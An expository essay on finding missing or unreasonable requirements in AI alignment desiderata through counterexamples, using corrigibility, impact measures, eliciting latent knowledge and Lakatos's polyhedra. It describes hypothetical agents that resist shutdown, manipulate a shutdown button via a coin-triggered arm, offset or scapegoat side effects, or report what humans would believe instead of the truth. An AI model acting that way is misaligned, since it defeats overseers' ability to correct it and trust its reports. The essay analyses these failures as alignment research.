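# Missing and unreasonable requirements: using counterexamples to test lists of desiderata in AI alignment

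## What a list of requirements claims

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Many of its problems are unsolved, and nobody can yet define exactly what a solution to them would be. Researchers often state such a problem by listing properties that a solution should have, which they usually call desiderata, or requirements. A proposal is anything that someone puts forward as satisfying the list, whether a design, a definition or an algorithm.

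The list itself can be wrong. If it is missing a requirement, a bad proposal can satisfy everything on it, and the requirement needs to be added. If it includes an unreasonable requirement, good proposals fail, and that requirement needs to be weakened or deleted. A requirement is unreasonable if a good solution could do without it, or if no solution can satisfy it along with others worth keeping. Researchers find out which repair they need mainly through counterexamples, which are bad proposals that satisfy the list or good ones that don't.

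### Why researchers write lists

A list that researchers still use comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. An agent with a fixed goal can usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps running, so by default it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at the agent's goal, a utility function U_N that they do not fully trust, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U with these properties:

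1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down once someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to bring a press about.
4. U gives it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues admitted that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. A list of requirements is useful at that stage because people can be confident that an agent should not disable its off switch long before they can define corrigibility. A list also makes it possible to describe partial progress. For example, Soares and colleagues could report that under one proposal, utility indifference, the agent shuts down on command but will not give up even a little utility to make the machinery it builds obey the shutdown button too.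 *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on research method, suggests another reason to state requirements informally at first, which is that an informal problem leaves room for several formalisations while the key concepts are still confused.

### Three separate claims

Someone who publishes a list of requirements may be making up to three claims. The sufficiency claim is that anything that satisfies the list is acceptable. The necessity claim is that anything acceptable satisfies the list. The consistency claim is that something can satisfy the list. None of these claims implies another, and authors do not always make clear which they intend.

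Soares and colleagues were fairly careful. They wrote that a solution "must meet at least" the five requirements, so they claimed only that the requirements are necessary. On consistency, they said they knew of no solution that met all five.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) described a safety layer for utility-maximising agents and proved, within a mathematical model and for a large set of non-hostile environments, that the resulting agent satisfies all five requirements and a sixth of his own. One such agent is enough to show that the requirements are consistent, at least under the model's assumptions. But in a 2020 revision he reported that a later paper of his contains an agent that provably satisfies all these requirements and is still less corrigible than one would ideally like. This second agent is a counterexample to the claim that the requirements are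 sufficient, though Soares and colleagues never claimed that the five were enough.

It matters more to anyone who uses the list as a definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this: it restates the five requirements, in paraphrase, under the heading of a definition of corrigibility, finds that existing proposals meet them only partially, and offers a design meant to meet them all. A definition carries a sufficiency claim whether or not the original list did. (Holtman's agent might fail the paraphrased version, which seems to cover honesty as well. Someone would have to check.)

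The necessity claim has critics too. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the requirement not to prevent a press gives the most useful definition by itself, and that the requirement not to cause a press goes too far. If so, the list rejects some acceptable agents, and each is a counterexample to necessity.

### The set picture

Sets make the three claims easy to keep apart. Let G be the set of acceptable proposals. For each requirement, take the set of proposals that satisfy it, and let S be the intersection of all these sets, so that S contains exactly the proposals that satisfy the whole list. Then:

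- sufficiency: S ⊆ G
- necessity: G ⊆ S
- consistency: S ≠ ∅

If both inclusions hold, S = G and the list picks out exactly the acceptable proposals. Consistency must be stated separately because an empty S is a subset of every set, so a list that nothing can satisfy is trivially sufficient but useless.

Suppose there are ten proposals, numbered 1 to 10, and only 1 to 4 are acceptable. The list has two requirements. Proposals 3 to 8 satisfy requirement A, and proposals 1 to 6 satisfy requirement B. So G = {1, 2, 3, 4} and S = {3, 4, 5, 6}. The list is wrong in both ways, because it excludes 1 and 2, which are acceptable, and admits 5 and 6, which are not.

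Proposals 5 and 6 are bad but meet every requirement on the list, so a requirement is missing. They do not show which one, because any new requirement that excludes both would fit this evidence, even a foolish one that also excludes proposal 3. Proposals 1 and 2 are good but fail, which is more specific evidence because we can check which requirement they fail. Both satisfy B and violate A, so A is not necessary. B is necessary, since every member of G satisfies it.

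Making S equal to G requires both deleting A and adding a requirement C that only proposals 1 to 4 satisfy. Deleting A alone enlarges S to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which includes all the good proposals but also the bad ones. Adding C alone shrinks S to {3, 4}, so everything that passes is acceptable, but 1 and 2 are still excluded. If 3 and 4 turn out to be impractical to build, excluding 1 and 2 is a serious loss, and people may conclude that the problem is harder than it is.

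Now keep the same ten proposals and the same G, but change the list. Requirement A holds of {1, 2, 3, 4}, B of {1, 2, 5} and C of {3, 4, 5}. Any two of the requirements have a proposal in common, and no proposal satisfies all three, so S is empty and the list is inconsistent. Deleting any one requirement restores consistency, but the results differ:

| Deleted | What then passes | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
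| C | 1 and 2 | yes |
| B | 3 and 4 | yes |
| A | 5 | no |

A is the only requirement that every acceptable proposal meets, and deleting it leaves a list that only a bad proposal satisfies. But an impossibility proof shows only that S is empty, which doesn't identify the requirement to drop. Choosing one takes outside knowledge about which proposals are acceptable, or about why each requirement was on the list. It is also possible that G is empty because the problem has no acceptable solution, in which case an inconsistent list may be perfectly accurate.

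### Two other explanations of a mismatch

The toy case assumes that everyone reads the requirements correctly and knows which proposals are good. In real cases, S and G can seem to differ because someone has misread a requirement or misjudged a proposal, and the list as intended may need no change.

The formal version of a requirement may be wrong. Soares and colleagues used a mathematical stand-in for manipulating the button: actions that change the probability of a press but are worse by the standard of U_N. Utility indifference, which corrects the agent's utility after a press so that it expects the same amount whether or not a press occurs, passes a test of this form. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not choose an action that is even slightly worse by that standard in order to change the probability.

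Then they put the agent in a world with a coin. U_N is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. As a side effect of the correction, the agent values each action at the U_N it expects given that the button isn't pressed. Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The agent therefore builds it, causing its own shutdown half the time.

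The list already requires, in words, that the agent have no reason to cause a press, so adding a sixth requirement against such arms would be a mistake. The formal test was narrower than that wording, and Soares and colleagues had said that their formal description was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

Alternatively, the verdict on the proposal may be wrong. *Corrigibility* describes a case where this could happen. An agent spends extra effort making sure that a new sub-agent is corrigible. The programmers see this, decide that the agent is trustworthy, and become less likely to press the button. An observer who considered only the extra effort and the lower probability of a button press would call this manipulation. A list that passed the agent would then seem to be missing a requirement, and the observer might add one that forbids agents from being visibly careful.

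### Impact measures and Turner's sixteen requirements

The list of requirements for another problem, impact measurement, is longer than the list for corrigibility and better shows how requirements accumulate and interfere with each other.

Suppose that a robot earns reward for reaching the far side of a room, and that a vase stands in its path. Its reward function makes no mention of the vase, so the robot has no reason to go round it. Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they cannot foresee everything that an agent might damage. An impact measure is an attempt at a general remedy, a penalty meant to keep the agent's effects on the world small whatever its goal. In the simplest form the agent maximises

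reward − λ × impact

where the number λ sets how heavily impact counts. The difficulty is to define impact. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the usual approach: choose a baseline, often what would happen if the agent took no action, and penalise deviations from it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known versions. Relative reachability penalises an action for reducing the agent's ability to reach desirable states, which encourages the agent to keep its effects reversible. Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing, and penalises an action that substantially changes how well the agent could pursue them. The idea is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably also has a large effect on what people care about. *Calibrating Conservatism* builds on this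 method, replacing the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

In 2018 the alignment researcher Alex Turner listed sixteen requirements that an impact measure would have to meet for people to trust it with arbitrarily powerful agents. He did not group them, but they fall roughly into five categories.

| Family | Requirement | What the measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Goal-agnostic | work with any goal, trading impact against it smoothly |
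| | Value-agnostic | need no knowledge of human values |
| | Representation-agnostic | give the same result however the agent describes the world |
| | Environment-agnostic | work in any computable environment |
| What it penalises | Scope-sensitive | penalise larger impacts more |
| | Irreversibility-sensitive | penalise impacts more the harder they are to undo |
| | Robust | catch every objectively impactful action |
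| Evasion and side effects | No offsetting | give no reason to cancel effects artificially |
| | No clinginess or scapegoating | neither police other people nor use them |
| | Dynamically consistent | give no reason to get round the penalty, now or through successors |
| Human control | Corrigible | never make the agent less corrigible |
| | Shutdown-safe | penalise plans that are dangerous if interrupted |
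| | Knowably low impact | let people bound the impact before switching the agent on |
| Quality of the design | Natural kind | rest on one crisp, universal concept |
| | Apparently rational | work without hacks |
| | Plausibly efficient | be computable, at least approximately |

Value-agnosticism is on the list even though the point of limiting impact is to protect things that people value. Turner argued that impact measures are useful as insurance against a failure to teach an AI system human values. A measure that depended on learned values would fail whenever that teaching failed.

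Shutdown safety is about plans that are harmless only if the agent finishes them. An agent juggling bombs may do no damage as long as it keeps juggling, but nobody could safely switch it off.

The clinginess requirement deals with a trade-off. If the measure penalizes the agent for every change in the world, the agent has a reason to police other people, for example by stopping them from breaking vases. But if it exempts other people's actions, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting someone else to break the vase.

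Offsetting is a subtler kind of evasion. In an example Turner took from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

Lists can also differ in what they leave to be inferred. Krakovna and colleagues listed four requirements, including that the agent be penalized for an effect if and only if the effect is unnecessary for its objective. Turner omitted this one from his own list. He thought that its benefit would follow from his other requirements, and that most of the difficulty was hidden in the word "unnecessary".

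Turner said that no existing approach met his standards but that he believed one could meet all sixteen, which is a consistency claim. He presented the list as what a safe measure requires, but he also invited readers to suggest requirements to add or remove, which left both sufficiency and necessity open. (He later withdrew his endorsement of this way of grading impact measures.) The sixteen are also not equally easy to apply. Turner thought that some could be checked by inspecting a design and others proved, but conceded that being a natural kind and being plausibly efficient were subjective. Two competent people could therefore disagree about whether a proposal belongs to S.

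One possible addition to the list is that an impact measure should work under partial observation, which none of the sixteen desiderata explicitly requires. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that existing impact measures depend on observing the state of the environment, and that advanced agents will work in settings too open and complex for anyone to observe fully.

### Builder and Breaker

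Some alignment researchers search for counterexamples through a game between a Builder, who makes proposals and argues for them, and a Breaker, who looks for ways in which they fail. The best-known description is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI model that predicts what a security camera will show. The model may in effect know that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the predicted picture looks fine. The goal is to train an add-on to the model, a "reporter", that answers questions truthfully from what the model knows.

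In each round, the Builder proposes a training method, such as rewarding correct answers to questions so easy that human judges are sure of them. The Breaker describes a possible world in which the method might go wrong, such as one where the model and the humans represent events in different terms. The Builder then says what the reporter ought to learn in that world, which here is to translate the model's terms into human ones. The Breaker looks for something bad the reporter could learn instead. An obvious candidate is to work out what a human viewer would believe and give that as the answer. A reporter that does this agrees with the translating reporter on all the easy questions, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for humans to notice, which is when the truth matters most.

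The Builder may reply that the Breaker's scenario is implausible or contradicts itself. If the reply succeeds, the Breaker has to find another scenario; otherwise the Builder needs a new proposal. Christiano and colleagues let the Breaker use any possible case, however unlikely. Other researchers dispute this choice. One person can also play both parts. *My research methodology* describes alternating between proposing a plausible algorithm and finding a plausible story of how it fails. An algorithm fails if it produces a badly misaligned system or cannot compete with less careful algorithms.

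*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the game as cooperative, with each player mainly responsible for one kind of error. It gives the Breaker two jobs: to show that an assumption is implausible, and to find cases that fit all the Builder's assumptions and still end badly. The second job is to look for proposals like 5 and 6 in the toy case. Proposals like 1 and 2 are harder to find this way, because people tend to discard a proposal that fails a listed requirement before asking whether it was acceptable anyway. Someone, most naturally the Builder, has to go back and defend it.

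## Checking that the counterexample counts

To establish that a list is missing a requirement, a Breaker has to show that some proposal satisfies every requirement on the list and is still unacceptable. The list's defender can dispute either point, sometimes correctly. For instance, the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button already violates the list as Soares and colleagues worded it. But a defender who is allowed to reinterpret the wording after every counterexample will never have to change the list.

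Mathematicians have long had the same argument about theorems. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) wrote it as a debate in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. His students debate a claim of the form "all As are Bs", which is also the form of a sufficiency claim.

### The polyhedra

A polyhedron is roughly a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The students find that V − E + F = 2 for every regular polyhedron, as Leonhard Euler did in 1750, and one of them guesses that it holds for all polyhedra.

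Their teacher offers a proof based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. If the surface is thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. With one face gone, V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, we remove the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps the total the same, until only one is left. It has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, so its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

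A student named Alpha responds with a cube that has a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. Each of the two surfaces contributes 2, so the total is 4. (The mathematician Simon Lhuilier, who published this case in 1812–13, got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where some crystals had other crystals inside them.) Another student, Delta, calls the nested cubes a monster and denies that they are a polyhedron. He argues that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so Alpha has shown the class two polyhedra.

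Alpha then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, and another two at a single vertex. Each pair forms one connected surface, and each gives 3. Delta says that he never meant just any system of polygons. The argument continues in this way, with a new clause for each new case:

| Case | V | E | F | V − E + F | Delta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cubes | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | A polyhedron is a surface |
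| Tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge |
| Tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 | A path joins any two faces without passing through a vertex |
| Star-polyhedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | The edges of a polygon do not cross |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Through every point, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | An edge has two vertices |

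The faces of the star-polyhedron are five-pointed stars, and Delta denies that a star is a polygon. The picture frame fails his new condition because any plane through a point in its opening cuts the wood in two separate places. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ernest de Jonquières really did propose this condition. Lakatos wondered whether de Jonquières had noticed that it also excludes some dented polyhedra without holes, for which the formula is true.

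Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. The teacher objects that it can dismiss any counterexample by redefining "polyhedron", the words in its definition, or the words in their definitions.

Another student, Rho, saves the formula by redescribing the case. He counts the star-polyhedron's faces as 60 small triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Alpha is willing to accept this description alongside his own, but points out that the star-polyhedron is still a counterexample under his own. People can redescribe a counterexample to an alignment proposal in the same way. An agent that deceives its operators under one description may be "managing their expectations" under another, and a defender of the list has to explain why only the second description matters.

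### The Perfect Definition

Early in this exchange Alpha loses patience and sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. He says this "Perfect Definition" would settle the dispute for ever, and nobody would need to study the subject again. Lakatos found real mathematicians who came close to doing this. Ludwig Schläfli accepted star-polyhedra in general but rejected the one under discussion because it does not satisfy the formula. Richard Baltzer suggested a different name for polyhedra that break the formula, because he did not consider them genuine.

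The equivalent in a list of requirements is a requirement such as "causes no catastrophe", which comes close to saying "is acceptable". Adding it makes the list sufficient, but the list no longer helps anyone find or recognise a good proposal, because you can't check the new requirement without already knowing whether the proposal is acceptable.

When discussing his sixteen requirements for impact measures, Turner similarly said that one could add a requirement that the measure stop catastrophes from rising to the top of the agent's preferences. This comes close to stating what an impact measure is for. Writing it down would be useful, because people need a stated goal to judge the list against. It would do harm only if someone counted it as a requirement and then thought the list explained how to prevent catastrophes.

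Labelling the things that have the desired property can also lead to a discovery. J. F. C. Hessel, who rediscovered several of Lhuilier's exceptions, used "Eulerian" as shorthand for polyhedra that satisfy the formula. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the Eulerian polyhedra turned out to be those that can be deformed into a sphere. This second description is informative because we can check whether a surface is a deformed sphere without first working out V − E + F. A researcher who starts with the label "safe" likewise needs a second description that can be checked without first knowing whether a system is safe.

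### Stretching a concept

Near the end of the dialogue a student named Pi takes Delta's side. When Euler and his contemporaries spoke of polyhedra, Pi says, they had in mind convex ones and a few with dents. The formula was true of all of these, and the proof worked. Then someone defined a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, without realising how much that covered, and critics seized on the definition. Delta's growing pile of clauses kept the old meaning. His critics were the ones who had changed it, by what Lakatos calls concept-stretching. (In a footnote he admitted that this is not quite what happened, since Kepler had described star-polyhedra long before Euler.)

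Pi concludes that a counterexample of this sort leaves us with a choice. In the old language the picture frame is not a polyhedron, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. We can stop there, or we can widen the language so that the frame counts as a polyhedron and then look for a better theorem. Pi thinks that science advances by the second route, and that all the interesting refutations involve a change of language, unlike the correction of a simple mistake such as miscounting the edges of a cube.

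Requirements can also be read in ways nobody intended. Suppose a list says an agent must shut down after someone presses the button, and a Breaker describes an agent that shuts down a century later. A defender could fairly say that the Breaker has only exploited loose wording. But there is more reason to take such cases seriously in AI than in geometry. If designers turn the wording into a formal objective and a machine searches for whatever satisfies it, that search will include the unintended readings.

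But the stretching has to stop somewhere. A sceptical student, Kappa, argues that every statement is true if one reads its terms narrowly enough and false if one reads them widely enough. He even argues that two and two can make five, because two articles weighing two pounds each, packed in a one-pound box, make a five-pound package. Gamma, until then one of the keenest critics of the formula, protests that Kappa will soon be reading "plus" as "times". Kappa replies that only gibberish is safe from refutation, so people can have meaning or certainty but not both. Theta, another student, says that they must stop stretching concepts when it destroys more than it builds, and that they might allow it only for certain terms. Lakatos ended the dialogue without saying exactly where to stop.

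The philosopher Gregory Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, regarded this as a serious gap. He observed that if "polyhedron" can mean anything, mathematicians will have to define the faces and edges of continuous functions. Lakatos gave no way to tell mathematically interesting stretching of a concept from the "merely vexatious" kind, and Currie doubted that any general criterion exists. His best suggestion was that interesting stretching leads to significant new conjectures, which he admitted was hardly a satisfactory answer. It is even less satisfactory for someone who must decide now whether to change a list of desiderata, since nobody yet knows what the change will lead to.

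Larvor points out in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* that refutations are rare in mathematics and almost absent from its twentieth-century history. Critics often say that no other theorem developed the way Euler's did. The classroom story is therefore weak evidence about how research usually goes. But Larvor keeps its idea that a field needs two kinds of argument. In a formal deduction, each term must keep one meaning throughout, or the argument equivocates. The other kind conflicts with this rule because its purpose is to change what terms mean, as people find defects in their concepts and improve them.

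Someone testing a list can sensibly accommodate both by doing them at different times. They can hold the wording fixed while checking whether a proposal satisfies it, and if the wording then seems wrong, change it openly and check again. When his students cannot agree on a definition, Lakatos's teacher asks for a counterexample that even the most restrictive one would admit (the Perfect Definition excepted). Likewise, a Breaker who finds a case that fails under every reasonable reading of the requirements does not need to settle which reading is correct.

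### Three tests for excluding a case

Not every exclusion is a dodge. Delta's first one, that a polyhedron is a surface, looked like an excuse when he made it. Yet Lakatos noted that mathematicians later adopted it for a good reason. Cauchy's proof works by stretching a surface, and a pair of nested cubes has two surfaces, each of which the proof handles separately. So the fact that someone thought of an exclusion only after seeing the counterexample does not discredit it. The polyhedra suggest three better questions to ask:

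1. Is there a reason for the exclusion that is independent of the claim it protects?
2. Does the argument for the claim use that reason?
3. Could the narrowed claim still turn out to be false?

Schläfli's exclusion fails on the first question, because his only reason for rejecting the star-polyhedron was that it did not fit the formula. An independent reason usually has consequences for other cases, including some that its user would rather avoid, so a reason that applies only to the awkward case is suspect.

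The second question catches a more respectable mistake. A student named Beta first lists exceptions as they come up: the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and then, once the teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, without "multiple structure" either. The teacher asks how he knows that the list of exceptions is complete. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, where he feels safe. Convexity is an ordinary geometrical property that has nothing to do with the formula, so his reason is independent. But Cauchy's proof never uses it. What the proof needs is, among other things, that the surface can lie flat after losing a face, and plenty of dented polyhedra meet that condition. Beta has excluded them for nothing. (Writing the condition that the proof needs into the claim itself is what Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation.)

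In alignment, someone might make the same mistake when defending a method of supervising an AI system. They argue that the method is safe, a critic finds a failure that involves internet access, and they restrict the claim to offline systems. If the original argument never depended on whether the system was offline, the restriction excludes the critic's example but gives no reason to expect offline systems to be safe.

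This question also exposes a weakness in many lists: nobody has written down an argument that the requirements are sufficient. Until somebody does, we can't tell whether an exclusion matches what the argument requires.

The third question is meant to identify Perfect Definitions. If "genuine" polyhedra are defined only as those that satisfy the formula, then "All genuine polyhedra satisfy the formula" cannot be false. By contrast, "All convex polyhedra satisfy the formula" could be false, and Gamma tries to refute it with the cylinder.

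Someone still has to judge whether a reason for an exclusion is good, so these questions do not supply the general criterion that Currie thought impossible. An exclusion that fails these questions may still be correct, but its defender then needs to find a better reason for it.

### If people had cared about Go

One critic of Turner's list wanted an impact measure that would, by itself, rule out every scenario of human extinction while still allowing most of what people already used AI systems for. The critic doubted that a measure could do even this if it was also agnostic about values, goals, representations and environments. Suppose people had cared enormously about never losing to a machine at games. Then AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go, would have been a catastrophe. A value-agnostic measure has to treat AlphaGo the same way in both cases, so it must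 either permit a catastrophe in the imaginary world or forbid a harmless program in the real one.

Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for example by switching it off. He said human goals are not the kind for which a single defeat would be an irreparable disaster. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. The impact measure works if people can recover from the bad things an agent does.

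The reply "our goals are not like that" could easily be monster-barring, depending partly on what it means for a measure to be value-agnostic. If it means that the measure would be safe whatever people valued, the Go example refutes the claim. The example does not refute the weaker claim that the measure is safe for actual people without using any information about their values, because it changes what people value.

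Turner's reply does well on the first question because it is a claim about people, which one can investigate without knowing anything about impact measures. It also has consequences for other cases, and Turner was willing to apply it to breaking a vase, the standard example of what impact measures are supposed to prevent. The critic asked whether, by the same reasoning, a low-impact agent could break a vase if people could buy another. Turner said yes, if breaking vases was the agent's goal. Otherwise, he said, a small penalty would remain, and the agent would have no reason not to go around the vase.

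Turner's argument also relies on an assumption about the general shape of human values. A measure that preserves people's ability to achieve their goals will protect what they care about only if what they care about is recoverable in this sense. A list that asks for value-agnosticism ought to state that assumption. On the third question, Turner said that a terrible outcome with low objective impact would refute him. He had not seen one but said one might exist. The critic agreed that the Go example was rather extreme and that it was probably fine to assume people have no goals of that form.

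Wei Dai, who has long written on decision theory and AI safety, was less ready to assume this, because people might have the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. That goal isn't silly, but it has the same form as the Go goal, since a single violation is enough to fail.

One of Turner's two replies was that suffering inside an AI system's own computations is a separate problem, a special kind of catastrophe that he had not meant his claim to cover. This sounds a lot like Delta. Turner did have a reason, since the formal models then in use left the agent's reasoning out of the environment, so it could not count as an impact. But that is a limitation of the models, and it doesn't make the outcome acceptable.

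In his other, better reply, he doubted that people hold the goal in so absolute a form. Extreme suffering has already happened, so anyone who wants it never to happen has already failed. He thought it more likely that people want as little of it as possible. Wei Dai answered that people may specifically want not to be responsible for it, and that a superintelligent system could cause far worse suffering than any so far, so there would still be much to lose.

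Wei Dai then asked about an agent that uses extreme suffering for extortion, which might require very little physical activity. Which of the sixteen requirements covers that? Turner expected the measure he favoured to usually penalise such a plan, because extortion would give the agent more power or make people want to switch it off. But he was not sure that temporary harms belonged on the list. Wei Dai pointed out that temporary harm is still harm, and that people generally understand an impact measure as a way to avoid harmful side effects.

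By this stage they were disagreeing about which outcomes are acceptable, and reading the requirements more closely could not have settled that. Turner's narrower aim of preventing losses from which people cannot recover is reasonable, and it can justify leaving out temporary suffering. But for anyone who wants the list to rule out harmful side effects in general, the counterexample is real. If the list is meant for the narrower aim, it should include a statement of that aim.

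### An agent that searches for proofs

Someone has proved that the proof-length counterexample satisfies the stated condition, so critics can dispute only the judgement that the result is wrong.

The problem is to say what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, when its actual choice follows logically from its program. Ordinary implication can't tell us, because a false assumption implies everything. If an agent provably takes action 2, we can prove both "if it takes action 1, it wins a million" and "if it takes action 1, it wins nothing". Researchers call the missing notion a logical counterfactual. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the mathematical foundations of agency, conjectured roughly that if there is a short proof that φ implies ψ, and no proof or only a much longer one that φ implies not-ψ, then ψ would be true if φ were.

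*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe U and an agent A that refer to each other. PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

- U pays 5 if the agent takes action 2. If the agent takes action 1, U pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not.
- A takes action 1 if PA can prove the statement "if A takes action 1, then U pays 10". Otherwise it takes action 2.

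Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 looks as though it would pay 10. Let φ be "A takes action 1" and ψ be "U pays 0". Surprisingly, PA proves that φ implies ψ. The argument goes as follows:

1. Add to PA the assumption that A takes action 1 and U does not pay 0. Call the result T. The aim is to show that T is inconsistent.
2. In T, PA must be consistent, because otherwise U would have paid 0.
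3. In T, A took action 1, so by A's definition PA proves "if A takes action 1, then U pays 10".
4. PA can verify that it has this proof, so it also proves that A takes action 1, and therefore that U pays 10.
5. So PA already proves the assumption that T added. Since PA is consistent, adding the assumption causes no contradiction, and T is consistent too.
6. Steps 2 to 5 took place inside T, so T has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent.
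7. T is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the added assumption. In other words, PA proves that if A takes action 1, U pays 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, that φ implies not-ψ. By the same theorem of Gödel's, PA has models (structures in which all its axioms hold) in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In such a model, PA proves everything, including the statement A searches for, so A takes action 1 and U is 0. The implication therefore fails in a model of PA, so it cannot be a theorem of PA.

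The conjecture's condition therefore holds, so the conjecture implies that if A had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and, by the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent. In fact A takes action 2 and receives 5. This was the better choice according to the conjecture, but intuitively A would have received 10 by taking action 1, and doing so could hardly have made PA inconsistent.

A defender could reply that the situation is so odd that intuition about it is worthless. This reason is independent of the conjecture, since people's intuitions about self-reference are often bad, but it is vague and would dismiss almost any counterexample in the field. The counterexample's author anticipated the reply and gave a specific reason for trusting intuition here. Step 3 infers from A's taking action 1 that its search had succeeded. Since the search causes the action, this step reasons backwards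 from effect to cause. That is logically valid, but it isn't how people work out what would have happened. To find what would follow from a different action in a causal model, one cuts the links between the action and its causes and follows only its effects. Here, that means the search still fails, PA is still consistent, and action 1 yields 10.

The case isn't especially contrived either. The agent reasons much like modal UDT, a proof-searching decision procedure that researchers were already studying, and U's value depends on the action taken, unlike in decision problems that punish one program by name. An account of logical counterfactuals that excluded such agents would exclude some of the agents for which it was most needed. The defender could insist that "what would have happened" just means whatever has the shortest proof, but that would make the conjecture impossible to refute and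 turn it into another Perfect Definition.

The conjecture is about the lengths of proofs, but in this example one of the two proofs does not exist, so the author gives a second version in which both do. In this version, A searches only for proofs up to some length n. PA can still prove that action 1 leads to 0, with a proof whose length grows only like the logarithm of n, or roughly the number of digits in n. PA can now also prove that action 1 leads to 10, with a proof that runs the agent and shows that it takes action 2, which makes the implication trivially true. But every such proof must be longer than n, because A would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. A large enough n therefore makes the proof of the counterintuitive answer shorter by any chosen margin, so the counterexample also works if the conjecture only requires the other proof to be much longer.

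## Finding the requirement that is missing

Once a counterexample has survived such objections, everyone can agree that the list lets something bad through. They may still disagree about what to add, and the quickest requirement to write is usually a ban on the particular thing that went wrong. The following procedure takes longer, but it produces a requirement with a reason behind it:

1. Try degenerate proposals first. These are trivial constructions, such as an agent that never acts.
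2. Simplify the counterexample until it would stop working if anything more were gone.
3. Write out the argument that was supposed to lead from the list to the goal, and find the step that fails.
4. State that step as a requirement, in terms general enough to apply to proposals that look nothing like the counterexample.

Steps 3 and 4 are what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation. They are easiest to follow with Euler's formula, which has a proof to examine.

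### Incorporating a lemma

Cauchy's proof relies on three claims, or lemmas: that the surface will lie flat once we cut out a face, that each diagonal adds exactly one edge and one face, and that we can then remove the triangles without changing the total. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue values the proof because it divides one claim into three, which gives critics more claims to challenge. He doesn't think it makes the formula certain.

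Gamma challenges the last of these claims. The teacher has let the class remove triangles in any order, so Gamma removes one from the middle of the flattened cube. This removes a face but no edges or vertices, so the total changes. Yet the cube still satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the argument, whereas a global counterexample refutes the conclusion.

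The teacher replies that he should have said triangles on the boundary. Gamma then finds an order in which the eighth of the cube's ten triangles is on the boundary, but removing it also removes two edges and no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. The teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists. He has changed the proof twice without changing the theorem, which is reasonable, since nobody has yet shown that the theorem is false. Similarly, a Breaker who refutes one step of the argument for a list has shown that the argument needs repair, but the list needs a new requirement only if a bad proposal satisfies all the existing ones.

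Alpha's nested cubes are a global counterexample because they refute the formula, giving 4 instead of 2, and a local one because they break the first step of the proof. Removing a face from either cube leaves the other closed, so the surface can't be stretched flat. The claim that failed therefore becomes a condition of the theorem: V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron whose surface can be stretched flat once we remove a face.

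This condition also excludes the two pairs of joined tetrahedra and the picture frame, none of which will lie flat after losing a face. Delta needed a separate clause for each. But the cylinder meets the condition and still gives 1. If we remove its top, the bottom and side flatten into a disc with a ring around it. The proof fails at the next step, because a cylinder has no vertices and therefore no diagonals to draw. Being able to flatten a surface doesn't guarantee that this step will work, so the theorem also needs the condition that diagonals can divide every face into triangles.

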